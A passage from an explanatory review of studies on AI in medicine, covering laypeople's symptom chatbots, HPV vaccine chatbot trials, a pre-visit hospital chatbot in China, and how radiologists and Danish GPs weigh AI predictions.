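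The second and larger loss happened after the LLM gave a correct suggestion. The LLMs named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants then named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than random choice would have.

Wrong answers carried no penalty, so a participant who copied down every condition the LLM mentioned would have had about a 69% chance of being marked correct, twice the rate participants achieved. Participants may not have realised this, and outside an experiment it would be unwise to take every suggestion equally seriously. But the gap shows how often people were shown correct information and didn't include it in their answers.

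The experiment can't establish whether participants underweighted the LLM's advice, because the researchers did not ask them for a first guess before the conversation. Someone who ignored the LLM and kept their own wrong idea therefore looks the same as someone who trusted it and picked the wrong item from its list. The transcripts contain hints of both. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident", while another seems to have held back information to test whether its suggestions were right.

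A much larger trial could separate the two. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is a registry entry from Huazhong University of Science and Technology for an experiment with 6,360 people. Participants answered questions about a medical scenario, consulted either an LLM from the Chinese company DeepSeek or a search engine, and then answered again. The entry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

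### Whether newer models would do better

The Oxford participants used models from 2024, and today's are much stronger. More medical knowledge would not have helped much with naming conditions, since the older models already did this correctly 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario. They had more room to improve at choosing a course of action. A newer model could also help with better questions, or by making clear which of its suggestions matters most.

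*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that developers neglect the first of these because they test models on cases that somebody has already written up. In ordinary medicine, doctors close that gap by questioning the patient to take a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one. People seem willing to answer such questions from a chatbot. In interviews reported in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), members of the public valued a chatbot that asked for missing context, even when this delayed its answer by several turns.

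The usual tests, medical exam questions and simulated patients, would not reveal whether a new model had solved the problem. For some scenarios in the Oxford study, an LLM scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions, while the people using it scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with an LLM playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

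OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines how urgently the product tells people to seek care, but no members of the public used it in the test. The paper also cites earlier research in which LLMs recommended less urgent care when the message mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were nothing to worry about.

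The Oxford participants were also paid volunteers reading about somebody else's symptoms. Real patients know what their pain feels like and have more reason to keep asking questions, but they may be frightened or want reassurance, so it's hard to say whether they would do better or worse.

### A vaccine chatbot against a leaflet

In the Oxford study, people came to the chatbot with a question. Health agencies also hope to use chatbots to change the minds of people who have already decided against something, such as a vaccine. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the UK. Their children were old enough for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical and other cancers, but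 had not had it as far as the parents knew. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 on a scale from 0 to 100.

About a week later, the researchers randomly assigned each parent to one of four groups. One group got no message. Another read 600 to 700 words of material from their country's health authorities. The other two talked to GPT-4o, which was given the parent's main reason for not vaccinating and instructions to encourage vaccination. It wrote in its usual style for one group and kept each reply to three sentences for the other. Parents had to spend at least three minutes on the material or the conversation.

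The table shows how much higher the parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating was than in the group with no message.

| Group | Straight afterwards | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official material | +13.5 | +6.1 | +5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | +12.1 | +3.3 (not significant) | +3.7 (not significant) |
| Chatbot, short replies | +8.4 | +3.8 | +3.0 (not significant) |

A trial that compared the usual chatbot only with no message would have shown a gain of 12 points. Compared with the official material, the same chatbot was 1.4 points behind, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the chatbot with short replies was significantly worse. The first comparison is relevant to a parent who would otherwise have read nothing, and the second to a health service deciding whether to pay for a chatbot when it already has a leaflet.

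Sehgal and colleagues describe another trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot raised parents' intentions more than a brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did. Parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, so the extra time may explain the chatbot's advantage.

Inaccuracy does not seem to have limited the chatbot's effect. A clinician reviewed 50 of its most evidence-heavy replies and found all of them accurate and appropriate. The leaflet was also good. In the experiments on new conspiracy theories, by contrast, a fact sheet barely changed beliefs. One possible reason for the difference is that parents' doubts are easier to predict. The listed reasons they rated most important were side effects, the view that vaccination is a family decision, and the child not being sexually active, and one well-written page can address those for almost all parents.

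Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the official material had the more durable effect, but their data support this only weakly. After 45 days, the material's effect was statistically significant and the chatbots' effects were not, though the usual chatbot's effect of 3.7 points was close to significant. The differences between the material's effect and the chatbots' were only 2 to 3 points and could be due to chance.

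Parents were also more likely to drop out of the chatbot groups. Between 33 and 39 people in each chatbot group started the second survey but never gave a final rating, compared with 9 to 11 in each of the other groups. The researchers filled in the missing answers statistically, which works only if the people who left resembled those who stayed. If parents left because the chatbots annoyed them, the table makes the chatbots look slightly better than they were.

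### From intention to vaccination

A parent may believe that a vaccine is safe and intend to book an appointment, but never do it. The main outcome in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues was intention to vaccinate. The closest measure of belief was how much weight parents gave to 13 reasons for not vaccinating, which fell in all three groups that received information. The researchers later asked parents whether their child had been vaccinated and found no significant increase in vaccination in any group.

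That last result is very imprecise because only 82 parents reported a vaccination by day 45. The odds of vaccination with the usual chatbot were 1.72 times those in the group with no message, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.89 to 3.31, so the trial could have missed a doubling of the odds.

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, found nearly the opposite pattern in China. They randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province to either usual care or two weeks' access to a GPT-4 chatbot that drew its answers from a database checked by public health experts. The analysis covered 2,671 parents of unvaccinated girls.

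In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment within the two weeks, compared with 1.8% of the control group. Most of these were self-reported bookings. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the control group. Parents in the chatbot group were also more likely to consult a health professional about the vaccine (49.1% versus 17.6%).

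Yet the chatbot had no detectable effect on parents' willingness to vaccinate or on their confidence in the vaccine. It did improve their knowledge, by 0.7 points out of 10. Behaviour changed without any measurable change in willingness, probably because more than 70% of these parents were already willing at the start, whereas most parents in the other trial had been unwilling. Willing parents need to know which vaccine to ask for, what it costs and where to book it, and the chatbot's database covered all of this.

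The length of the conversations is unlikely to explain the difference between the trials. The Chinese parents typically logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes. Reminders are a more plausible explanation. The researchers sent the chatbot group a link every four days and the control group nothing, so some parents may have booked because the messages reminded them about the vaccine. A control group that received a leaflet and the same number of reminders would have tested this explanation.

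The effort an action takes also seems to matter. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) describes a trial with 915 American adults who were not up to date with bowel cancer screening. Sehgal and colleagues report that a chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test but not to have a colonoscopy, which is more invasive and harder to arrange.

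In an experiment reported in *Bloom* (2025), 54 people used a fitness app for four weeks, either with or without an LLM coach. Those with the coach came to believe more strongly that exercise was good for them. Both groups became more active, and the coach gave no visible advantage, though a study this small could have missed a modest one. Without the comparison group, the researchers might well have credited the coach with the whole increase in activity.

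### Acting on advice about symptoms

There is less evidence on whether people act on what a chatbot tells them about their symptoms. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that experiments mostly recorded what people intended to do. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey in which 30 of the 63 people who used chatbots for health information said they had followed the advice, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites. Chen and colleagues cite other research in which a large majority followed chatbots' personal advice even when the stakes were high. Surveys like these depend on people's memory and on what they happened to ask.

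*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a recent evaluation by Cotte and colleagues of patients who used an AI symptom checker. The patients became less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately. This is more encouraging than the Oxford result, but Xi's summary does not describe a randomised comparison. A purpose-built symptom checker may also differ from a general chatbot in an important way, by asking the questions itself.

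The strongest evidence on real care comes from the experiment by Chen and colleagues at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and July 2025. When patients booked an appointment online, the researchers randomly offered half of them a medical chatbot to use before the visit. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had been offered it, so in most cases they never received its advice.

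Even so, the offer reduced the share of medical visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. If the offer affected only those who used the chatbot, using it reduced the share with a prescription by about 27 points and raised the share with a test by about 16.

These changes match what the chatbot told people. It attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of those of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned ordinary medication in 11% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned it in 59% of its replies. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' input, which suggests that patients passed on the advice and these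 doctors took it into account.

Chen and colleagues attribute the slant to developers' fear of legal liability, since a company is more likely to be blamed for a harmful drug than for an unnecessary test. Overprescribing is well documented in China, so fewer prescriptions may have been an improvement. The experiment shows that the advice had an effect, but the researchers did not judge whether each patient had needed the drug or the test, so it is unclear whether the advice was right.

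The study also found another mismatch between intention and behaviour. In a survey after the visit, patients who had been offered the chatbot said they were less likely to follow their doctor's advice, but hospital records showed no material change in whether they bought their medicines or completed their tests. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, so those who did may not be typical.

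## Radiologists shown AI predictions more accurate than most of them

People who asked chatbots about symptoms often left out details the AI needed, then failed to pick out its correct suggestions. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, should do better on both counts. An AI tool for reading X-rays analyses the same image they do, so nobody has to describe the problem to it, and they have years of training to help them judge its answer.

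Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 professional radiologists predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists moved their beliefs towards the predictions, but on average their diagnoses did not improve. They reported their beliefs as probabilities, so the researchers could compare those probabilities with a Bayesian benchmark and estimate what went wrong.

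### How the experiment worked

Most of the radiologists worked through teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for hospitals. They examined chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's health system. For each possible finding, they used a slider to estimate the probability that the patient had it and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual about the heart or the middle of the chest).

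The researchers tested four conditions: the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which estimated the probability of each finding from the image alone. The clinical history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can change how an image should be interpreted. For example, a cloudy area suggests pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

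Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with five chest specialists. Each specialist had at least ten years' experience and read every case with its clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average probability the specialists assigned to it was above 50%.

The best way to measure the AI's influence is to compare a radiologist's answers on the same case with and without it. A group of 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital system read each of 60 cases four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. This seems to have worked, because AI predictions from earlier sessions did not move later answers towards them. Another 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it, but their answers could also have changed because they took a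 second look. The other 159 never saw the same case twice, so memories of an earlier reading could not affect their results.

### Closer to the AI but no closer to the specialists

The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random patient with the finding than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own answer would have raised the score to 0.88.

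The table shows the average effects of the two kinds of information. The first two rows are in points on a 0-to-100 scale, where the specialists' verdict is 100 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent.

| Measure | X-ray alone | Change with AI | Change with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the AI's prediction | 21.2 | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| Distance from the specialists' verdict | 22.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
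| Seconds per patient | 154 | +5.9 | +8.1 |

Radiologists moved their assessments about a fifth of the way towards the AI's predictions, but their average distance from the specialists' verdict did not shrink. The 95% confidence interval for the change in that distance runs from an improvement of about 0.5 points to a worsening of about 1.1, which rules out a large average benefit. The AI did not save time either.

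Clinical history reduced the error by 4%, which suggests that radiologists can use information the AI lacks. But the benefit shrank to 0.2 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers first calibrated the radiologists' answers, converting each reported probability into the frequency with which the specialists found the condition.

The AI's average effect was near zero because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists' answers improved when the AI put the chance of a finding below 20%, and got worse when its prediction was in the uncertain middle of the range. The AI also improved the answers of radiologists who had been unsure on their own and worsened the answers of those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Regression to the mean may explain part of the difference between these two groups of radiologists, but it can't explain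 the difference between low and uncertain AI predictions, because the AI's prediction for a case never changes.

Someone who follows Bayes' rule and has correct beliefs about a source should not do worse, on average, after hearing from it. The radiologists did worse when the AI's predictions were uncertain, so they were making some mistake beyond giving good advice too little weight.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same data with a different measure, counting an answer as right if it was on the same side of 50% as the specialists' answer. Across 15 findings, accuracy was slightly higher with the AI (90.6%) than without it (90.1%). But most of these findings are rare, and a radiologist who called every one of them absent would also have been right more than 90% of the time. The measure is therefore a weak test of whether the AI helped radiologists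 catch disease.

Radiologists differed a lot, and 48% of them did better with the AI on the two main findings. Martin found that less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI, as did those whose confidence better matched their accuracy. The less accurate radiologists had more room to improve, and those with better-matched confidence may have been better at judging when to rely on the AI. Neither association was statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists, so these traits may not reliably predict who will benefit.

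### The estimated updating model

To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues estimated a version of the weighted Bayes' rule that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. It has one weight for the AI's information and another for the radiologist's own. In logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, it is:

$$\log\frac{p(\omega=1\mid s^A,s^H)}{p(\omega=0\mid s^A,s^H)} = b\,\log\frac{\pi(s^A\mid\omega=1,\tilde{s})}{\pi(s^A\mid\omega=0,\tilde{s})} + d\,\log\frac{\pi(\omega=1\mid s^H)}{\pi(\omega=0\mid s^H)}$$

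Here ω is 1 if the patient has the finding and 0 if not. s^A is the AI's prediction, and s^H is what the radiologist learns from the X-ray and the history, if there is one. p is the radiologist's probabilities, and π is the correct ones. The left side is the log odds that the radiologist reports after seeing the AI's prediction. On the right, b is the weight on the AI's likelihood ratio, and d is the weight on the odds from the radiologist's own reading.

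The remaining symbol, s̃, is what the radiologist takes into account when judging how informative the AI's prediction is. It should be s^H, because a prediction adds less information if it reflects something the radiologist has already noticed. If the radiologist overlooks this and treats the prediction as independent evidence, s̃ is empty. Bayes' rule corresponds to b = 1, d = 1 and s̃ = s^H.

The researchers could not observe everything a radiologist saw in an image, so they used the radiologist's answers without AI as a substitute. They then trained a statistical model to estimate the probability of the specialists' verdict from those answers and the AI's predictions. The resulting benchmark is right only if the answers capture everything, apart from the diagnosis itself, that links the radiologist's reading to the AI's. If radiologists noticed relevant details that their answers did not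 reflect, the benchmark will be somewhat inaccurate.

The best-fitting version had b = 0.26, d = 0.88 and an empty s̃. The estimates came from 11,420 comparisons in the two groups that read the same patients with and without AI. On a statistic where higher values mean a worse fit, this version scored about 3, while two versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap each scored about 30.

The model therefore describes two errors by radiologists. The first is automation neglect, which here means that b is smaller than d. With b = 0.26, a radiologist treats an AI prediction with a likelihood ratio of 9 as if it were only 1.8. The participants in the experiments by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, who had no opinion of their own to defend, would have treated it as about 5. The second error, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect, is treating the AI's prediction and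 one's own reading as independent.

### Why double counting can do harm when underweighting cannot

The homeowner who gave the roof report half the weight it deserved ended at 56%, which was too low but still between the starting point of 30% and the correct answer of 79%.

If a radiologist's only error is underweighting the AI, its prediction changes their decision only when Bayes' rule would change it too. They may fail to use good advice, but on average their decisions can't get worse. This is strictly true only if they give their own reading full weight (d = 1), but the fitted value of 0.88 is fairly close. When the researchers simulated radiologists who underweighted the AI but allowed for the overlap, AI help improved their answers at every level of the AI's prediction.

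Treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence is more dangerous because the AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients like this one have the finding, and the image contains a shadow with a likelihood ratio of 4. The shadow raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI then gives a high prediction because of the same shadow. The prediction adds no new information, so the radiologist's belief should stay at 31%. A radiologist who counts the prediction as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 9, and ends up with a belief of 64%.

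That can change what happens to the patient. The typical radiologist in the experiment acted as if a false alarm were half as bad as a missed finding, which implies recommending follow-up when the probability of a finding is above about 33%. The patient would go home at 31% but gets follow-up at 64% because the radiologist counted one shadow twice. Underweighting the AI reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With the fitted weights, the radiologist in this example would end at 41%, still above the threshold.

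A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent of their own can even move their belief in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding, a radiologist puts the chance at 50% after seeing the X-ray, and a well-calibrated AI puts it at 30%. The AI's figure is twice the average, so on its own it is evidence for the finding, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. A radiologist who treats it as independent would raise their estimate to 71%. But if both predictions are imperfect readings of the same image, the AI's lower figure is a reason to lower the estimate, probably to somewhere between 30% and 50%.

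Agarwal and colleagues looked for cases like these in the data. They compared the correct change in each radiologist's belief with the change that would have been correct if the AI's prediction had been independent. The table shows how AI help changed the distance, in points, between radiologists' beliefs and the specialists' verdict, along with the changes three models predicted.

| Correct change, compared with the change for independent evidence | Share of readings | Observed | Bayes' rule | Underweighting only | Both errors |
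|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, at least as large | 25% | −9.5 | −20.8 | −14.3 | −1.8 |
| Same direction, smaller | 52% | +3.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Opposite direction | 23% | +4.2 | −8.5 | −6.0 | +2.3 |

In the last two groups, the AI's predictions made radiologists' answers worse, and only the model with both errors predicts that. This is good evidence for double counting, although the model greatly underestimates how much the AI helped in the first group.

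Averaged over the three groups, following Bayes' rule would have reduced the error by about 7.7 points, roughly a third. Perhaps half of that gain comes from correcting radiologists' poorly calibrated probabilities rather than from the AI, since calibrating their answers to the X-ray alone lowers the average error from 22.6 points to 18.7. Radiologists still missed a substantial benefit, which is why Agarwal and colleagues favour leaving most cases to either the AI or the radiologist alone. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) also uses these data to study that choice.

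### How far to trust the diagnosis of the error

The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than the evidence for double counting. When the researchers calibrated the radiologists' own readings before estimating the model, the weight on the AI rose from 0.26 to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologist's own reading fell from 0.88 to 0.64. On this estimate, radiologists gave too little weight to both sources and only slightly favoured their own readings. The version of the model with double counting still fitted better than the alternatives, though all versions fitted worse than they did without the calibration.

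Whether the AI is more accurate than most radiologists also depends on the standard used to judge them. When the researchers replaced the five specialists' verdict with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of radiologists. An experienced specialist's opinion is probably worth more than a typical participant's, but either can be wrong about the patient. The finding that the AI didn't help radiologists on average depends less on how the answers are scored. Under six other scoring methods, the AI's effect on error ranged from a reduction of 0.6 points to an increase of 1.9.

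CheXpert dates from 2019, and newer image classifiers may be more accurate. A better classifier would probably be uncertain less often. Since the harm came from uncertain predictions, it might help radiologists more even if they got no better at using it.

The radiologists may also have reasoned correctly from mistaken beliefs about the AI, like the homeowner who didn't know how good the roof tool was. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether this or faulty reasoning explains the results. They told participants that the AI used only the X-ray and had performed at or near expert level in earlier research, and showed them 50 X-rays with its predictions. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. But a radiologist can know that a tool is accurate overall without knowing how often it makes the same mistakes they do.

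The AI's percentages may also have misled the radiologists. In the largest group, its predictions averaged about 31%, but the specialists found the conditions in only about 15% of readings. AUC does not measure this mismatch because it depends only on how the AI ranks patients. A prediction of 30% from this AI may therefore have been weak evidence for a finding, or even evidence against it. Radiologists who took the percentages at face value and moved their own estimates partway towards them would have ended up with estimates that were too high when the AI was uncertain, and become more accurate when it gave a very low number. That is roughly what happened, so misunderstanding the AI's scale could explain some of the apparent double counting.

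Experience might correct such misunderstandings. About 60% of the participants had used some AI tool for radiology before, but none had used the one in the experiment for long. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI tool for finding pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off.

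This could mean that the radiologists learned how reliable the tool was, or that they stopped checking it so carefully. It is unclear which, because for most patients nobody independently established whether there was a clot. The tool's interface also improved over the period. But the hospital data do show that the weight doctors give an AI in their first few dozen cases may be a poor guide to the weight they give it later. Even after years of use, some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all of them.

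### Studies in which AI help improved readings

In many other experiments, radiologists did better with AI. The largest recent example is a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual system, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Both cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the AI also cut the reading workload by 44%.

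The AI in this trial also decided which mammograms needed one reader and which needed two, so part of the gain may have come from directing radiologists' attention to the riskiest cases rather than from how they responded to its predictions. However, in the trial reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), using AI to decide which chest X-rays radiologists should read first had no significant effect on the lung cancer pathway.

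Studies of how accurately doctors read scans with AI help mostly find an improvement. A meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, found that AI help raised the share of fractures that doctors caught by 13 percentage points and the share of healthy bones they correctly cleared by 2 points. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians caught 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without it, but it reports that the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

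AI has also improved the detection of nodules, small growths that are occasionally cancer, on chest X-rays. *AI Improves Lung Nodule Detection on Chest X-Rays*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a randomised trial that found this improvement, and *Randomized Prospective Trial Suggests AI Improves Lung Cancer Screening* (2023), from the medical news site AJMC, adds that false alarms did not increase. The results are less clear for CT scans. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reports that some studies have found more false alarms when radiologists use AI to look for nodules.

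These results may differ from those of Agarwal and colleagues because the AI gives a different kind of help. In detection tasks, an AI can mark a spot that the radiologist overlooked. The radiologist can then check whether it is a fracture, and is unlikely to count the same evidence twice because they had not noticed it before. CheXpert gave the radiologists only a list of probabilities. A radiologist who has already examined the X-ray and then sees "40%" cannot tell which part of the image the number reflects.

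A small study of brain scans fits this explanation. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, five readers looked for strokes that are hard to see. The AI alone detected 94% of strokes but also flagged half of the scans without one. With its help, the readers detected 91% of strokes, up from 75%, and correctly cleared 84% of stroke-free scans, down from 89%. They accepted most of the AI's correct detections and rejected most of its false alarms. They also outlined the damaged area more accurately, which suggests that the AI had shown them where to look. However, about two-thirds of the scans contained a stroke, and readers who expect to find something may respond to AI differently from those in ordinary practice.

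No experiment described here used the same AI to give some radiologists a location and others only a probability, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. It matches a pattern Sánchez found across medicine. AI help improved doctors' performance in randomised trials of detection, but in the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in the review, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, those who could not scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

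## The same medical signal labelled as AI or as a familiar test

The radiologists seem to have given the AI's predictions too little weight, but they might have done the same with a second opinion from any source. To find out whether people discount information because an AI produced it, an experimenter has to keep the information the same and change only where people think it comes from.

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish general practitioners to estimate how likely it was that a patient had a urinary tract infection, then to estimate again after receiving a positive or negative result. For some doctors the result came from an AI tool, and for others from a urine dipstick, a test strip they use routinely. Both sources had the same stated accuracy, but doctors changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI.

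### How the experiment worked

Antibiotics cure bacterial urinary infections but do nothing for several other conditions with similar symptoms. A laboratory culture can tell them apart, but it takes two to four days. In the meantime, doctors rely on symptoms and on dipsticks, which test for signs of white blood cells and for nitrite. The experiment used the white-cell result. The researchers told doctors throughout that the nitrite result was negative, so that it would not affect their responses.

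In late 2025 the researchers invited doctors from all of Denmark's primary care clinics, and doctors from about a fifth of them took part. The invitation did not mention AI, which should have kept it from attracting mainly AI enthusiasts or critics. Each doctor read descriptions of six invented female patients aged 22 to 35. Their symptoms ranged from occasional burning to severe pain, and half of the patients had type 1 diabetes, which makes an infection more dangerous. For each patient, the doctor estimated the probability of an infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. The doctor then saw a randomly chosen positive or negative result and answered both questions again.

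The researchers randomly assigned 179 doctors to the AI tool and 193 to the dipstick. They described the tool as clinically approved and said it predicted the culture result from the patient's medical records and current dipstick result. They told both groups that their test had a sensitivity of 80% (positive for 80% of infected patients) and a specificity of 60% (negative for 60% of uninfected patients).

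The patients were invented, so there was no true diagnosis to compare the doctors' answers with. The researchers could instead calculate a Bayesian benchmark from each doctor's first estimate and the stated accuracy, which determines how far each result should move a belief. For the radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues had to estimate the equivalent benchmark statistically.

### Why a negative result should count for more

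A positive result appears in 80% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected ones, so it doubles the odds of infection (a likelihood ratio of 2). A negative result appears in 20% of infected patients and 60% of uninfected ones, so it divides the odds by three (a likelihood ratio of 1/3).

A doctor who starts at 50% should move up to 67% after a positive result and down to 25% after a negative one. The researchers based these figures on a real dipstick test with a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 58%. Those exact values give 66% and 25%, so the rounding hardly matters.

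Medical schools teach this asymmetry with the mnemonic "SnNout", which means that a negative result on a highly sensitive test helps rule the condition out. Danish doctors also learn a version of the rule for this dipstick.

### How far the doctors moved

The doctors changed their estimates by 18.5 points on average after a dipstick result and by about 10.9 points after an AI result. Huang and colleagues then used the same weighted form of Bayes' rule as the radiology study to estimate how much weight doctors gave to each kind of result. A weight of 1 is correct. The table shows what a doctor who starts at 50% would estimate with each of these weights.

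| Result | Bayes' rule | Dipstick (weight) | AI tool (weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% (1.07) | 65% (0.87) |
| Negative | 25% | 23% (1.12) | 35% (0.55) |

The doctors used the dipstick almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, so they were able to combine a test result with their own judgement. They also responded to positive AI results almost as strongly as they should have. Their main error was giving negative AI results about half the correct weight. A positive AI result raised their estimates by about 15 points and a negative one lowered them by about the same amount, as if both were equally informative.

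Participants gave negative AI results less weight than the usual underreaction to strong evidence would explain. The curve that Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler fitted to their own participants' answers would predict weights of about 0.96 for the positive result and 0.86 for the negative one. The usual underreaction would also have affected the dipstick, which had the same likelihood ratios.

The averages don't show how widely the doctors differed. About 34% of the AI group mostly ignored the tool, changing their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% of the dipstick group. The remaining doctors gave positive results a weight of 1.26 in the AI group and 1.15 in the dipstick group.

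That comparison somewhat overstates how much doctors responded to the AI, because it leaves out the third of the AI group who responded least but only a few doctors from the dipstick group. Even so, the doctors who used the AI gave its negative results a weight of only 0.77. They seem to have accepted the tool without noticing that its negative results were more informative. Persuading more doctors to trust it would not necessarily correct this mistake.

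### The effect on antibiotic prescribing

Doctors who give too little weight to negative results will treat more patients who probably don't have an infection. After a negative result, doctors prescribed antibiotics in 14% of cases with the dipstick and about 18% with the AI. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

The evidence is stronger for patients whom the doctor had planned to treat before seeing the result. Doctors dropped the prescription in 40% of these cases after a negative dipstick and in about 25% after a negative AI result. The difference was statistically significant but rests on only 210 cases. The source made no significant difference to prescribing after positive results.

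The direction of this effect depends on the test. If an AI tool's positive results were more informative than its negative ones, doctors who gave both equal weight would respond too little to the positives and might leave infections untreated.

### A dipstick result counted twice

The radiologists also appeared to count overlapping evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues had to infer the overlap from the data, whereas Huang and colleagues created it themselves, which makes their test cleaner.

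Each doctor judged three more patients, all with mild symptoms, and saw an AI prediction and a dipstick result that always agreed. The researchers told about half of the doctors that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and repeated this on every decision screen. They told the others that the AI had not used it.

If the AI's prediction already takes full account of the dipstick result, seeing that result separately adds no information. For one version of the tests, two positive results had a combined likelihood ratio of 2.8 if they were independent, but only 2 if the AI's prediction included the dipstick. Across all the cases, Bayes' rule implied that doctors should change their estimates by 7.3 points less when the results overlapped. They changed them by 0.2 points less, and the 95% confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 3 points.

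Fewer than 30% of doctors thought they could interpret the strip better than the AI, which might have given them a reason to look at it. Excluding these doctors did not change the study's finding. More than 75% thought it important to see the dipstick result separately, even though the AI's prediction already included it.

The extra result also seems to have affected treatment. In cases with mild symptoms, doctors prescribed antibiotics about 8% of the time when they saw only a positive AI prediction, and about 16% of the time when they also saw a positive but redundant dipstick result. This comparison covers only 130 cases, and the cases with both results always came later in the survey, so the order may have contributed to the difference.

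### Who ignored the tool, and why

After the first six cases, the researchers asked doctors to describe in their own words what they had considered when deciding whether to use the AI's result. Doctors who used the tool were more likely to mention its accuracy or say that it drew on more data than they had. Doctors who ignored it were more likely to express general distrust ("I don't trust AI yet", one wrote) or to object that they couldn't see how it reached its predictions.

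No doctor mentioned legal liability. This may be specific to Denmark, where malpractice lawsuits are very rare. The doctors also gave their reasons after making their decisions, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

Huang and colleagues linked the answers to national health records to see which doctors ignored the tool. These doctors were more likely to work in clinics that relied heavily on phone consultations and rarely used microscopes. They did not differ detectably from other doctors in age, gender, use of generative AI, antibiotic prescribing or the available measures of care quality.

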